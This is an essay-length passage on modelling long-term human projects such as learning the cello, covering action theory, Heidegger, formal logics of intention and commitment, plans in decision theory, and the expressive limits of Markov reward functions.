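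Ann was running a mile even though her ankle stopped her before the finish, so a formal rule cannot require that the moment fall within a longer stretch of time in which she runs a mile. *Modeling progress* (Nadathur and Bar-Asher Siegal, 2022) instead uses causal models, treating an action of this type as a series of stages leading to a culmination, after which it cannot continue. A modeller could then count Ann as running a mile because she had reached a stage on a causal route to the finish, whether or not she got there. This approach needs a finishing condition, which learning the cello does not have.

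### The smallest acts

Thompson's theory implies that whenever someone does something intentionally, she does a second thing because she is doing the first. She does the second thing for a reason, so it is intentional too, and she must do a third thing because of it, and so on forever. Thompson accepts this odd consequence for small acts. If he pushes a stone along a path, he has to push it to the halfway point, and before that to the quarter point, and he sees no good reason to deny that he does each of these intentionally.

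Hornsby replies that the man pushing the stone may have no idea where those points are. If someone picked a point at random and told him to push the stone there, he would have to find out where it was. He is pushing intentionally the whole time, but that does not make every stretch of pushing a separate action. Hornsby concludes that at any moment there must be something a person can do directly, without any further knowledge of how to do it.

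What someone can do directly seems to depend on skill. A beginner may have to draw the bow, stop it and turn it round as three separate tasks, while an experienced player just plays the scale. Hornsby's own example is a man who is good at buttering toast. An observer could divide the motion of his knife into a series of movements, but the man does not have a separate intention for each one.

### Ground projects

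*Thompson's "Naïve Action Theory"* (2011), a blog post, asks what explains the widest action, since no wider action contains it. One candidate is what Bernard Williams called a categorical desire. Most desires are conditional, in that people want a good meal or a roof over their heads given that they will be alive. A categorical desire does not depend on that assumption and can itself be a reason to go on living. Philosophers usually give projects as examples, such as fighting for justice or finishing a book. Williams also wrote of "ground projects", which give a person's life its meaning. Coscioni, Paixão and Teixeira (2022), in *A theoretical model of projects in motivated behavior*, note his view that someone whose ground projects fail may question whether to go on living. The cello need not be a ground project, since the woman could lose it and grieve without questioning whether to go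 on living.

Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, argues that no desire can do what Williams wants categorical desires to do. Williams's main case is an opera heroine who has lived for 300 years and is bored with everything. If she has lost her categorical desires, then on Williams's own account the original woman is no longer there to be bored, because he ties a person's identity over time to those desires. If she still has them, they have stopped giving her reasons, so something other than the desires must explain why they once did. A further desire to have them would not help, because she could be alienated from that one too.

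Mitchell-Yellin proposes values instead. Valuing playing the cello means thinking it good, responding emotionally to how it goes, seeing reasons in it and being moved by them. This is close to Betzler's account of having a project. Mitchell-Yellin also mentions Connie Rosati's point that finishing a book can be the object of either kind of desire. A modeller who writes "finish the book" as the agent's highest goal has therefore not recorded which kind of desire the agent has.

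### Heidegger's "for-the-sake-of-which"

Martin Heidegger traces a similar series in *Being and Time* (1927), starting from a tool. A hammer is for hammering, hammering is for fastening, and fastening is for protection against storms. That protection is for the sake of sheltering Dasein, Heidegger's word for the kind of being that each of us is. The last step differs from the others because shelter is for the sake of a way that Dasein can be, not for some further use. Heidegger calls this way of being the "for-the-sake-of-which".

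Many commentators take this to be a social role or a practical identity. On their reading, a professor sees a paper as something to write because she is trying to be a professor, and the woman sees a bow as something to draw because she is trying to be a musician. McKinney, in *Objectivity and Reflection in Heidegger's Theory of Intentionality*, thinks this would make Heidegger's theory circular, because Heidegger is trying to explain what it is to care about anything at all, and being a professor is just one thing a person may care about. McKinney suggests that all our intentional acts aim instead at self-maintenance, which means sustaining our ability to make sense of our surroundings and live in them. McKinney offers this as a way to avoid the circularity, without claiming to have shown that it is the better reading of the text.

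Self-maintenance has a drawback for a modeller because it would stand above all of everyone's intentional acts, so it could not distinguish the cellist from the professor. A role does distinguish them, but it leaves open why someone who is free to drop the role should be bound by it, which is another of McKinney's complaints. On either reading, the for-the-sake-of-which is not a result that anyone could complete. Being a musician, for example, is not something the woman can finish the way she can finish a scale.

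### Keeping a project going

Nobody can act directly at a distance in time, so the woman cannot do any of Tuesday's practice today. In *Agency and time*, Ferrero (2022) concludes that an extended activity depends on momentary acts to sustain it throughout. Sometimes each act just follows the one before, as on a leisurely walk or when someone piles up stones. Nobody could build a house that way, because the steps have to fit together and the builder must choose each one with the whole house in mind. Ferrero calls this kind of activity unified, and suggests that other animals probably manage only the simpler kind.

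Normally, someone engaged in a unified activity also keeps going because she still sees the merits that first drew her to it. If the woman had instead paid for a year of lessons in advance so that she would be ashamed to stop, she might practise just as much, but she would be manipulating her future self. A settled plan of the kind Bratman describes is usually enough to keep her from having to decide again every evening.

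Coscioni and colleagues offer a psychological model of the same process. Some psychologists have used "project" to mean the anticipation of action, and others to mean a set of actions with a common goal. In this model, a project is the whole process of forming intentions, acting on them and maintaining them. A situation gives rise to wishes, fears and expectations, some of which become intentions. When an intention is hard to form, act on or keep to, the person regulates herself, for instance by controlling her attention or emotions. Her acts change both her and her surroundings, which gives rise to new wishes. Short projects belong to longer ones. For example, a man's drive to his friend Peter's house to tell Peter that he loves him is part of a project of having a lasting relationship.

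The model usefully adds feedback from acts to wishes, since two years of practice may well have changed what the woman wants to play. But Coscioni and colleagues built it from earlier theories and did not test it experimentally. It is also too broad to identify what is special about projects. They accept that drinking a glass of water can be a project, so the model does not distinguish the coffee from the cello.

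Lukas Gloor, who writes about ethics, distinguishes life goals from life plans. People pursue a life goal for its own sake and with an "optimizing mindset", which means they try to prevent the goal from changing, pursue it in every part of their lives and look for more efficient ways to achieve it. They pursue a life plan without this mindset, usually to meet some need, such as status. A doctor may care a great deal about saving lives at the hospital but never plan a career around saving as many as possible and never consider donating to reduce poverty abroad. This doctor has a life plan. The woman probably has one too, although the cello is a project on Betzler's account. If both accounts are right, having a project does not require optimising anything.

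Gloor also allows for life goals that are not about outcomes. Achilles jumps into any battle without asking whether it is worth the risk. This would be a poor way to maximise his fame, but it makes sense if he is trying to live up to an image of the bravest warrior. Being a good parent may be another such goal. Gloor is not fully satisfied with this category. It resembles the role reading of Heidegger, in which a person acts for the sake of being something.

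### A tree of acts

The simplest way to formalise all this is to give each act one link upwards, to whatever answers the question "Why?". If w(x) is the answer for act x, then w(draw the bow) = play the scale, w(play the scale) = practise, and w(practise) = learn the cello. The links form a tree with the project at the top, and each one has a label for the relation involved:

- Learn the cello
  - Practise this evening (part)
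    - Rosin the bow (means)
    - Play the scale of G (part)
      - Draw the bow (part)

In a tree of nested actions, the actions above a given act show why the agent is doing it, and those below show how. Millgram compares Thompson's nested actions to computer procedures that call subroutines, and some planning programs use structures of this kind.

The tree is exact and yields predictions. If the woman gives up the cello, she should stop doing everything below it, including rosining the bow. If she only runs out of rosin, she should keep the goal and look for another way to achieve it. A list of wants and their strengths would not imply either prediction.

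A finite tree also shows where Thompson and Hornsby disagree, because it must have acts at the bottom with nothing below them. The woman does these acts for a reason, so they are intentional, but on Thompson's theory an act is intentional only if it has something below it. No finite tree can satisfy his theory, so a modeller has to follow Hornsby and stop at whatever the woman can do directly.

Unfinished actions are harder to model. If Ann hasn't finished her mile run, a tree of what she did contains strides but no mile run, while a tree of what she planned would contain the run even if she never left the house. The modeller can mark each act as complete, in progress or not begun, but has to decide when each mark applies. Suppose a neighbour has also had two years of cello lessons but has quietly given up. On Saturday morning neither woman is playing, and their past acts may form identical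 trees. They differ in what they would do on Tuesday, so the model needs a rule for when a project lapses.

An act can also become part of a project that the agent adopts only later. Another of Hornsby's runners, Clare, sets out with no distance in mind and decides to run a mile only after she has run a quarter of it. She runs the mile intentionally, but she did not run the first quarter because she was running a mile. Similarly, the woman may first have played a borrowed cello for fun. Those evenings are now part of how she learned, although she was not playing in order to learn at the time. A single link cannot represent both facts.

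Some acts serve several projects. When a cellist plays at her friend's birthday, the act belongs to the friendship as well as to the cello, so it needs two links upwards, and the tree of acts and projects becomes a more general graph. A model can easily allow for this, but it is harder to decide which links to draw. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to explain Davidson, Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut. He would also like a cream soda, which he could get there, but that is not why he goes. Davidson held that the reason someone acts on must be the one that causes the act. Some of his opponents use a counterfactual test instead. If Mary would have eaten her asparagus even if it had not been delicious, but not if it had been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. This test fails when either reason would have been enough. If the cellist would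 play at the party for the cello alone or for her friend alone, removing either reason changes nothing, so the test counts neither.

Projects with no final state, such as learning the cello, are the hardest to account for. A natural rule is that an act is complete when all its parts are. If the parts of learning the cello are the lessons a student has planned so far, she completes the project at the last of them, even if she has reason to take more. If the parts are all the lessons she could ever have reason to take, nobody can list them. Candace Vogler, who develops Anscombe's theory, treats an action as a series of steps towards the point where it stops. This fits making a salad, where it is irrational to go on chopping nuts after the salad is ready, but it doesn't fit playing the cello, because it isn't irrational to go on playing after mastering a piece.

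A programmer could replace the list of parts with a rule that repeats itself, such as "practise for a week, then apply this rule again". But a rule of the same form would fit the woman's laundry. Ferrero's example of a *perpetuum mobile*, a piece of music that could go on indefinitely, suggests that the rule leaves out how each part leads to the next. The player has to complete each passage, and the way it resolves leads into the next one. Likewise, what the woman should practise next week depends on how she played this week and on what she has begun to hear in the music.

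## Can commitment to a goal be defined in logic?

The woman has committed to playing at her friend's birthday in June, though she has not decided what she will practise next week. Her neighbour, who has quietly given up the cello, has made no such commitment. Several logicians and computer scientists have tried to define exactly what such a commitment is, and most start from the work of Michael Bratman.

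*Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. The woman's plan for June is partial because she has not yet chosen a piece or worked out how to get the cello across town. Because she intends to play, she has to solve these problems. Her intention also rules out conflicting options, so if a colleague invites her to the mountains that weekend, she does not weigh the trip against the party. If the music shop sends the wrong minuet, she notices and tries again. She would not do this for something she merely expected to happen. She does not reconsider whether to play unless something changes, which leaves her more time to think about how to play.

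Some intentions have no date. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) describes Bratman's "personal policies" as intentions meant to govern recurring situations indefinitely. Going to a cello lesson every Tuesday could be such a policy.

### Is an intention only a strong want?

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) points out that people sometimes intend to do things they do not want to do, such as exercise. In the behavioural sense of "desire", though, they do want to do them.

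Bratman has a better argument, which Roy summarises in *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents*. The woman can rationally want to be at the party and also want to be in the mountains on the same day, but she cannot rationally intend both once she sees that they conflict. Intentions also combine, so if she intends to play and intends to bring a cake, she should intend to do both, whereas someone who wants tea and wants coffee need not want the two together. And if she intends to play, she must at some point intend the necessary means, such as getting the cello to the house. These requirements don't apply to a want, however strong it is, so an intention is not just a sufficiently strong want.

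This is compatible with Sinhababu's view that an intention is a desire plus a belief. Someone who intends to play usually believes that she will, and it is irrational to believe that one will be in two places at once. The ban on conflicting intentions might therefore come from the irrationality of the beliefs involved. That explanation is less convincing when people intend something they doubt they will manage, as the woman may when she intends to play from memory.

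### A goal with only two ways out

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), define intention in terms of belief, choice and time. They represent a possible world as a single line of events from past to future. An agent believes whatever holds in every world that fits her beliefs. She picks out some of these worlds, and she has chosen whatever holds in all the worlds she picked. Because she must pick at least one, her choices, unlike her wants, cannot contradict each other. Choice therefore already has some of the consistency that Bratman requires of intentions, and the definition does not show that intention reduces to belief and desire.

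Their central notion is the persistent goal:

P-GOAL(p) = BEL(not p) ∧ CHOOSE(LATER p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(never p), not CHOOSE(LATER p))

In words, the agent believes that p is not yet true, has chosen for it to become true later, and will keep that choice at least until she believes either that p has come true or that it never will. Let p be "I have played at the party". If the woman has this persistent goal, she may stop aiming at it after the party or when she learns that her friend has cancelled it, but not just because her enthusiasm fades. Her desire for coffee isn't a persistent goal, because it will be gone by half past ten even if she has had no coffee and could still make some.

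The last part of the definition concerns what she will actually do, since each world has only one future. Under this definition, if she loses interest in May while she could still play, she did not have the persistent goal in March, however determined she was. It would be more natural to say that she had the goal in March and lost it in May.

Someone else can bring about a persistent goal. If the woman's goal is that her friend should have music at the party, a hired pianist will do. An intention to act requires more:

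INTEND(a) = P-GOAL(DONE(BEL(HAPPENS a)?; a))

The question mark stands for a test and the semicolon for "followed by". The agent is committed to having done the action a just after believing that she was about to do it, so playing in her sleep would not fulfill the commitment.

Cohen and Levesque define intending an outcome in a similar way, and their definition deals with a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man sets out to kill his uncle. The thought agitates him so much that he loses control of his car and runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man killed his uncle, but not in a way that fitted what he had chosen, so he did not do what he intended. The definition excludes one sort of luck, as fulfilment does.

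### Commitment for a further reason

An agent is fanatical if she drops a goal only when she believes that it has been achieved or that it never can be. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque also describe intentions that depend on an agent's other beliefs, goals and intentions. Such an agent has a reason q for her goal, and she can also drop the goal if she believes that q no longer holds.

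This lets a modeller link an act to a project. The woman intends to practise the minuet tonight relative to her intention to play in June, and she intends to play in June relative to her learning the cello. If she gives up the cello, she may drop her intention to play in June, and then tonight's practice. She doesn't have to, because the definition states only what must happen before she drops a goal, so she could keep practising the minuet for no reason without violating it.

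The reason q can also be "either this is part of learning the cello or it will please my friend". Then she is free to drop the party only when she believes that neither reason still holds. The definition thus records both reasons, whereas neither counted under the counterfactual test for which reason someone acts on. But q could also be "I still feel like it", and then her commitment is no firmer than a want. The definition allows any strength of commitment from fanaticism to whim, depending on the q that the modeller has to supply.

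A rule for when she would stop doesn't explain why she is acting now. Hobbs and Gordon address this in *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology* by defining what it is to try. Suppose Pat wants to meet Chris and drives to a grocery store where, unknown to Pat, Chris is shopping. The drive helps to bring about the meeting, but Pat is not trying to meet Chris. Hobbs and Gordon say an agent tries to achieve a goal only if she does something that is a subgoal of it, and does it because it is a subgoal. By this definition, the woman's scale is part of her project only if having the scale as a subgoal causes her to play it. This is close to Davidson's view, but written in a form that a computer can reason with.

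### Playing the same scale twice

The computer scientist Munindar Singh found that Cohen and Levesque's agents cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger explain why in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2007). Suppose a cellist has just played the scale of G, having believed that she was about to. To intend to play it again, she needs a persistent goal of having played it just after believing that she would. She can have a persistent goal only if she believes it is not yet true, but she has just made this one true. So she cannot intend to repeat the scale, although cellists often repeat scales intentionally.

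Creel and colleagues repair the definition by adding an expected outcome. The agent is committed to having done the act with a certain result, and she can intend the act again if she expects a different result. A lumberjack who swings an axe twice intends a deeper cut the second time. Someone who rings an alarm again a second later intends to warn whoever is in earshot by then. The woman may play the second scale to make her left hand shift more cleanly.

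They conclude that agents should not intend actions for their own sake, only for some effect. This works for the lumberjack, but suppose the woman plays the minuet again because she loves playing it. A modeller can make the formula allow the second performance by finding an outcome that differs, such as having played it twice this evening. That removes the contradiction, but it gives her a purpose she doesn't have, since she isn't playing in order to have played it twice.

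### Intention in branching time

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats intention as a basic notion, like belief and desire (the B and D of "BDI"). In its model, a possible world is a tree with one past and many futures. The branches are the agent's options, and she considers several trees when she does not know which world she is in. On the day of the party, the woman may consider one tree in which the trains are running and another in which they are not. Both trees have branches for taking a taxi and for staying at home, but only the first has a branch for taking the train.

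Her goals correspond to smaller trees, which keep only the futures she desires, and her intentions to smaller trees again, which keep only the futures she has committed herself to attempting. If she wants to get to the party by any means, her goal tree keeps both the train and the taxi. Once she decides on the taxi, her intention tree keeps only that. Since intentions have their own trees, a modeller can vary how long they last without redefining them. Rao and Georgeff describe three kinds of commitment:

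- A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until she believes that she has achieved it.
- A single-minded agent also gives it up if she stops believing that it is possible.
- An open-minded agent keeps it until she believes that she has achieved it or it is no longer one of her goals.

If the woman breaks her wrist in May, under blind commitment she still intends to play in June. Under single-minded commitment, she drops the intention once she no longer believes she can play. Under open-minded commitment, she would drop it then too, because goals have to be things she believes she can achieve, but she could also drop it with a healthy wrist if she decided she would rather listen. These definitions don't settle which kind of commitment is wise, and an agent can mix them, for example by being open-minded about ends and single-minded about means.

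To rule out endless delay, Rao and Georgeff add an axiom that an agent eventually drops every intention. Together with blind commitment, this has the strange consequence that the woman will one day believe she has played, because she must eventually drop her intention to play and can do so only by believing this. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that the result does not depend on her acting intentionally. They then prove a more useful result for a single-minded agent who performs only intentional acts and keeps her beliefs about where those acts lead. Singh similarly complained that Cohen and Levesque's assumptions allow an agent's goals to come true without her doing anything.

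The axiom causes more trouble for projects, because it also applies to intentions to keep something going. A cellist who intends to remain a musician would eventually have to abandon that intention. Rao and Georgeff mention that one could restrict the axiom to intentions to perform actions, and a model of the cellist would need a restriction like this.

Engineers have built systems on both theories. In an earlier thesis, also called *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel (2005) reports that a BDI system was first used to detect faults on the Space Shuttle, and that Cohen and Levesque's theory contributed to software for industrial robots and for teams of agents.

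### The side-effect problem

A man can intend to have a tooth filled, and believe that it will hurt, without intending to be in pain. A logic of intention should allow for this, but the usual tools make it difficult because they tend to treat someone who intends one thing as also intending whatever follows from it.

In Cohen and Levesque's theory, a dental patient picks his chosen worlds from those he believes possible. If he believes that fillings always hurt, then every world he has chosen contains pain, so he has chosen pain. Cohen and Levesque answer that he need not be committed to it. If he hears of a new anaesthetic, he can stop choosing pain without having felt any and without believing that he never will, so pain was not a persistent goal. But if he hears of no anaesthetic and expects pain until he feels it, then pain met every condition for a persistent goal. Creel and colleagues,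 whose repaired version of the theory inherits this answer, concede that it works "for the wrong reasons".

Rao and Georgeff wanted a solution that would hold even if the patient never changed his mind. In their logic, every tree he believes possible must contain one of his goal trees, but he may also have goal trees that match nothing he believes possible. If one of these contains a painless filling, pain is not in all of his goal trees, so it is not a goal. The drawback is that his goals then depend partly on worlds he thinks cannot exist. He also still intends everything that follows by logic alone from what he intends.

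Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that a person may fail to intend a consequence of what he intends for two reasons. He may not know about the consequence, as someone who has never heard of cysteine can intend to be vegan without intending to avoid it. Or he may know about the consequence but have no control over it. He can therefore intend one proposition and not another even when both are true in exactly the same worlds. For example, if a monarch always spends tax money on ceremonies, a citizen who knows this can intend that her taxes be paid without intending that her paid taxes go on ceremonies, although neither can happen without the other.

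Beddor and Goldstein proposed that people intend only what answers the practical question they face. Someone deciding between bus, tram and walking can intend to take the bus or the tram, since that partly answers the question, but does not intend whatever else follows from taking the bus. Khaitovich and Özgün show that this proposal still cannot separate paying the tax from funding the ceremonies, because it represents propositions as sets of possible worlds. Their own logic also represents what a proposition is about, so it can treat two propositions differently even if they are true in all the same worlds. Logics that can do this are called "hyperintensional".

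Lack of control does not seem to explain every case. Suppose the man downstairs hears the woman whenever she practises. She controls whether he hears, because she can choose not to practise, and she may have thought about him carefully before deciding, but she still does not intend him to hear. Bratman's account of what intentions do gives a simpler test. She does not look for ways to make sure he hears, does not reject a rubber mute on the grounds that it would stop him hearing, and does not try again when he gets back if he turns out to be away.

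### A database of planned acts

Yoav Shoham suggested a more practical approach in *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009). He treats an agent as a planner with two databases, one for beliefs and one for intentions. An intention is a pair (a, t), where a is an act and t is the time for it. The woman's intention database might contain (buy strings, Thursday) and (play the minuet, 14 June). This resolves Singh's example, because the scale at seven o'clock and the scale at five past seven are different entries.

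van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, develop a full logic for this view. They think that earlier theories concentrated on commitment to goals and neglected when an agent will act. They imagine a household robot, Bobby, which never drops a task but puts each one off until the last moment, and so arrives at the shop after it has closed. Bobby is committed to dinner but not to a time for shopping.

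In their logic, an agent may intend an act without believing that its preconditions will hold, as long as it does not believe that they will fail. Once it adopts the intention, it believes that the act will have its usual results, but only "weakly", because that belief depends on the intention. The woman can intend to play on 14 June without knowing whether the party will be indoors, and she can plan the rest of the evening on the assumption that she will have played. If she learns that she cannot play, she drops the intention, along with that assumption and any plans based on it.

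The agent must also weakly believe that it can carry out all its intended acts together. Van Zee, Dastani and colleagues showed that the condition in an earlier formal version was too weak. Even the stronger condition can have odd and unwanted results. Suppose that Bobby intends to buy food now and cleaning equipment later but cannot afford both, and he can only do both by robbing a bank in between. The database may then imply that Bobby will rob the bank.

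The database does not record purposes. *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective (Preliminary Version)* (2016) explains that Shoham treats the planner as a black box, so the reason for buying strings on Thursday stays in the planner. If the party is off, the woman can still buy the strings, and the entry remains coherent. Van Zee and colleagues do have Bobby cancel the shopping and the cooking when it learns that the dinner guests are not coming, but they get this result by treating the guests' attendance as an assumption behind the shopping. Bobby could still buy food without guests, so this assumption is a purpose of the shopping rather than a condition for being able to shop.

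Designers of language-model agents now use similar records. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), a pending intention has an objective, an optional condition that activates it, references to supporting evidence, and a label marking it as one-time or recurring. It stays pending until the agent resolves it, even if nobody mentions it again.

### Adding plans to decision theory

Roy asks whether plans can be added to standard expected utility theory. He uses a version by F. J. Anscombe (not the Anscombe who wrote *Intention*) and Robert Aumann, in which an agent chooses between lotteries that offer various prizes with given probabilities. A plan picks out a set of intended prizes. For the woman in June, these might be playing well and playing badly at the party.

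Her plan can then filter her options. Suppose a taxi gives her a 95% chance of getting there in time to play, a train 90%, and a lift with an entertaining but unreliable cousin 50%. If she considers only options with at least an 80% chance, she never compares the cousin's company with the comfort of the train. She chooses between the train and the taxi by her ordinary preferences, and may well take the train. According to Betzler, projects give people reasons to disregard some considerations, and this filter is a plausible model of those reasons.

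But the filter is hard to combine with expected utility. The standard theory assumes that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good for her as B, but filtering can remove that gamble. Roy proves that a utility function still exists in the special case where every excluded option has an admissible one that she likes equally. One could instead keep all the options and rank the excluded ones equal last, but Roy rejects this because the agent would then have to consider them all, which her plan was meant to avoid.

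His main theorem concerns a different use of plans. It ranks options only by the chance they give of an intended prize, so that the taxi beats the train, and it represents this ranking as the maximisation of expected utility. The utility function is simple:

u(x) = 1 if x is an intended prize, and 0 otherwise

The expected utility of an option is then the probability that the plan succeeds. Roy calls this only a "coarse-grained" utility function. It also assigns the same value to playing well and playing badly.

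The theorem needs strong assumptions about how plans vary with circumstances. One is that the agent's plan for "S but not T" is what remains of her plan for S after removing her plan for T. Roy doubts that this applies to all agents, and it excludes some of the most committed ones. If the woman intends to play whether or not it rains, removing her plan for rain leaves her with no plan for a dry day. The proof also has a gap. Roy ranks one option at least as high as another only if it gives at least as good a chance in every possible state. If the taxi is better in dry weather and the train is better in rain, neither ranks above the other, whereas expected utility ranks every pair. Ranking options by their average chance would close the gap, but then the theorem would show little more than that probabilities are numbers.

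### Projects, or goals that last?

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, offers a definition with more parts. An intention is a structure

i = (g, p, κ, τ, B)

where g is a target or a condition to maintain, p is a priority, κ says when the intention stays in force, τ says when it ends, and B is the set of permitted kinds of behaviour. An intention can also be dormant. On Saturday morning, the woman's intention to learn the cello is dormant while she makes coffee, whereas her neighbour no longer has one. Because g can be a condition to maintain, the cello does not need a finishing point. Ferreira proposes this as part of a theory of AI assistants and reports no experiments.

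For the cello, B would include scales, lessons and listening to recordings, and κ might be "as long as she cares about playing". For the laundry, B would include washing and ironing, and κ might be "as long as she wears clothes". Both fit the definition equally well. They differ in what the modeller fills in, and "cares about playing" leaves the hardest notion, caring, unanalysed.

The other definitions have the same limitation. Working overtime to buy an espresso machine can serve a persistent goal, each evening of work can be relative to that goal, the evenings can go into a database, and the plan can filter out invitations to the cinema. Overtime fits Cohen and Levesque's account better than the cello does, because it has an end that the worker can recognise. If the woman's persistent goal is to be able to play the cello, she loses it once she believes she can play. If her goal is to play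 better than she does now, she reaches it next month and has to form another.

The logics therefore define goals that last. They are more precise than a list of wants because they specify exactly what would release an agent from a goal, and engineers can build agents that obey the rules. They also capture two of the features that Betzler finds in projects, persistence and the exclusion of some considerations. But having a persistent goal doesn't give anyone a reason to be embarrassed by a sour note, or to value an evening's playing apart from what it leads to. A logician could add an operator for valuing an activity for its own sake, but it would need rules connecting it to what the woman does, feels and pays attention to. Those rules can't be written in terms of belief, choice and time alone.

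## Can a reward function express a project?

A modeller can use a logic of intention to specify exactly when an agent may drop a goal, but not how much the goal matters to the agent. A reward function can represent how much it matters, because it assigns a number to every step, but it is hard to design one that rewards the agent for sticking to the goal.

### Two days and two instruments

On Monday a beginner takes up either the cello or the piano, and on Tuesday he practises one of them. He doesn't mind which instrument he learns, as long as he practises the one he took up. He therefore ranks the policies cello–cello and piano–piano above cello–piano and piano–cello. Suppose Tuesday's state does not record which instrument he took up on Monday.

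A Markov reward function then has only four numbers to work with. It pays *a* or *b* for taking up the cello or the piano on Monday, and *c* or *d* for practising the cello or the piano on Tuesday. With discount rate γ, the totals are:

- cello–cello: a + γc
- piano–piano: b + γd
- cello–piano: a + γd
- piano–cello: b + γc

The first two totals add up to a + b + γc + γd, and so do the last two. If both matching policies had higher totals than both mismatching ones, the first two would add up to more than the last two. So no Markov reward function gives the ranking he wants, whatever the discount rate.

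A reward function can easily put one of the matching policies first. If each day of cello has a reward of 1 and each day of piano has a reward of 0, cello–cello has the highest total, but piano–piano has the lowest, below both ways of switching. Those rewards fit someone who likes the cello, whereas the beginner wants to stick to whichever instrument he starts.

One bit of memory removes the problem. If Tuesday's state records which instrument he took up, the reward on Tuesday can be 1 if he practises that instrument and 0 otherwise. The matching policies then total γ and the mismatching ones total 0. The reward is still Markov, because Monday's choice is now part of Tuesday's state. The bit can also be stored outside his head, for example by a rented cello in the hall.

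### How common are such goals?

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways to state a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as an ordering of policies, or as an ordering of possible courses of events. For each, the paper proves that some task in some environment has no Markov reward function that expresses it. One counterexample has the same structure as the beginner's two days. There are two states and two acts, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different act in each state. Any reward function that makes both acceptable policies optimal makes the other two optimal as well. In another example, an agent on a grid knows only its position and must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

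Abel and Ho restate this theorem too strongly, as if every finite environment contained such a task. In an environment with only one state and two possible actions, a reward function can express any choice of acceptable policies.

Abel and colleagues tested how often the problem arises in small generated environments, most of them with four states and three acts. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and used an algorithm to check whether a reward function could express each set. Nearly every setting included some sets that no reward function could express, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks are not a sample of human purposes, but "choose any instrument, then stick to it" accepts very different policies, and tasks of that kind were expressible least often.

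### Five axioms

Bowling and colleagues state their conditions for the reward hypothesis as five axioms about preferences over histories and gambles. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- **Completeness.** Given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
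- **Continuity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good for her as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same experience in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that experience.

They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a Markov reward function expresses them, provided that the discount may vary from one experience to another. The utility of an experience t followed by a history h is then

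u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The beginner violates the fifth axiom. On Tuesday he prefers to practise whichever instrument he practised on Monday, the cello or the piano. The factor γ(t) can shrink the difference in value between the two but cannot reverse it, so under this axiom Monday's practice cannot change which one he prefers. Anyone with a project has preferences of this kind, because taking something up changes what is worth doing next. We can again fix this by adding a record of the past to what the agent observes. Practising the piano with a cello in the hall is then a different experience from practising it without one, and the two can have different rewards.

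A person with projects might also reject independence. Suppose the woman considers only ways of getting to the party that give her at least an 80% chance of playing, as in Roy's model of plans, and picks the liveliest of these. A lively lift with her cousin gives her a 70% chance and a dull train gives her 90%, so she picks the train. Now a friend offers to toss a coin. If it lands heads, he will drive her there himself, which is certain to work. If it lands tails, she will travel the way she has picked. With the coin, her chance is 85% if she picks the cousin and 95% if she picks the train. Both pass the filter, so she picks the cousin, which reverses her preference. Bowling and colleagues describe a similar reversal in an agent that maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a limit. The woman's choice looks odd, because if the coin lands tails she will get into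 a car that she would have refused without the coin. It may be better to apply the filter to each choice as it comes up than to gambles as a whole.

Continuity implies that some chance of ruining her left hand is small enough to accept for a nicer cup of coffee. She might reject that, but she probably crosses a busy road to reach the better café, so her behaviour fits the axiom even if she would dislike hearing it put that way. Transitivity should not trouble her. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al.) questions completeness on the grounds that some goods may have no common scale.

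If only the fifth axiom fails, a utility function over whole histories still exists, and the modeller can turn it into a reward by adding enough memory to the state. If any of the first four fails, adding memory cannot produce a suitable reward.

### Balance and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of them.

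Suppose the woman has ten free evenings, wants to neglect neither the cello nor her friends, and scores the ten evenings by the number she gives to whichever gets less time. Ten evenings of cello score 0, ten evenings with friends score 0, and five of each score 5. If an evening of cello has weight v and an evening with friends has weight w, the weighted sums are 10v, 10w and 5v + 5w. The third is the average of the first two, so no choice of weights can make it higher than both.

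Memory solves this problem too. The state can keep separate tallies for the cello and for friends, and she can receive a reward of 1 whenever the lower tally goes up. Without discounting, her total is the number of evenings she gave to whichever she neglected more. In Skalse and Abate's version of the rule, however, the agent compares averages over chance. A coin toss between ten evenings of cello and ten with friends would then score 5, the same as an even split, since each gets five evenings on average. No memory could make a reward function match this score, because the expected utility of a coin toss always lies between the utilities of its two outcomes. But a woman who cares about balance has little reason to want that coin toss, so this failure matters less than the theorem might suggest.

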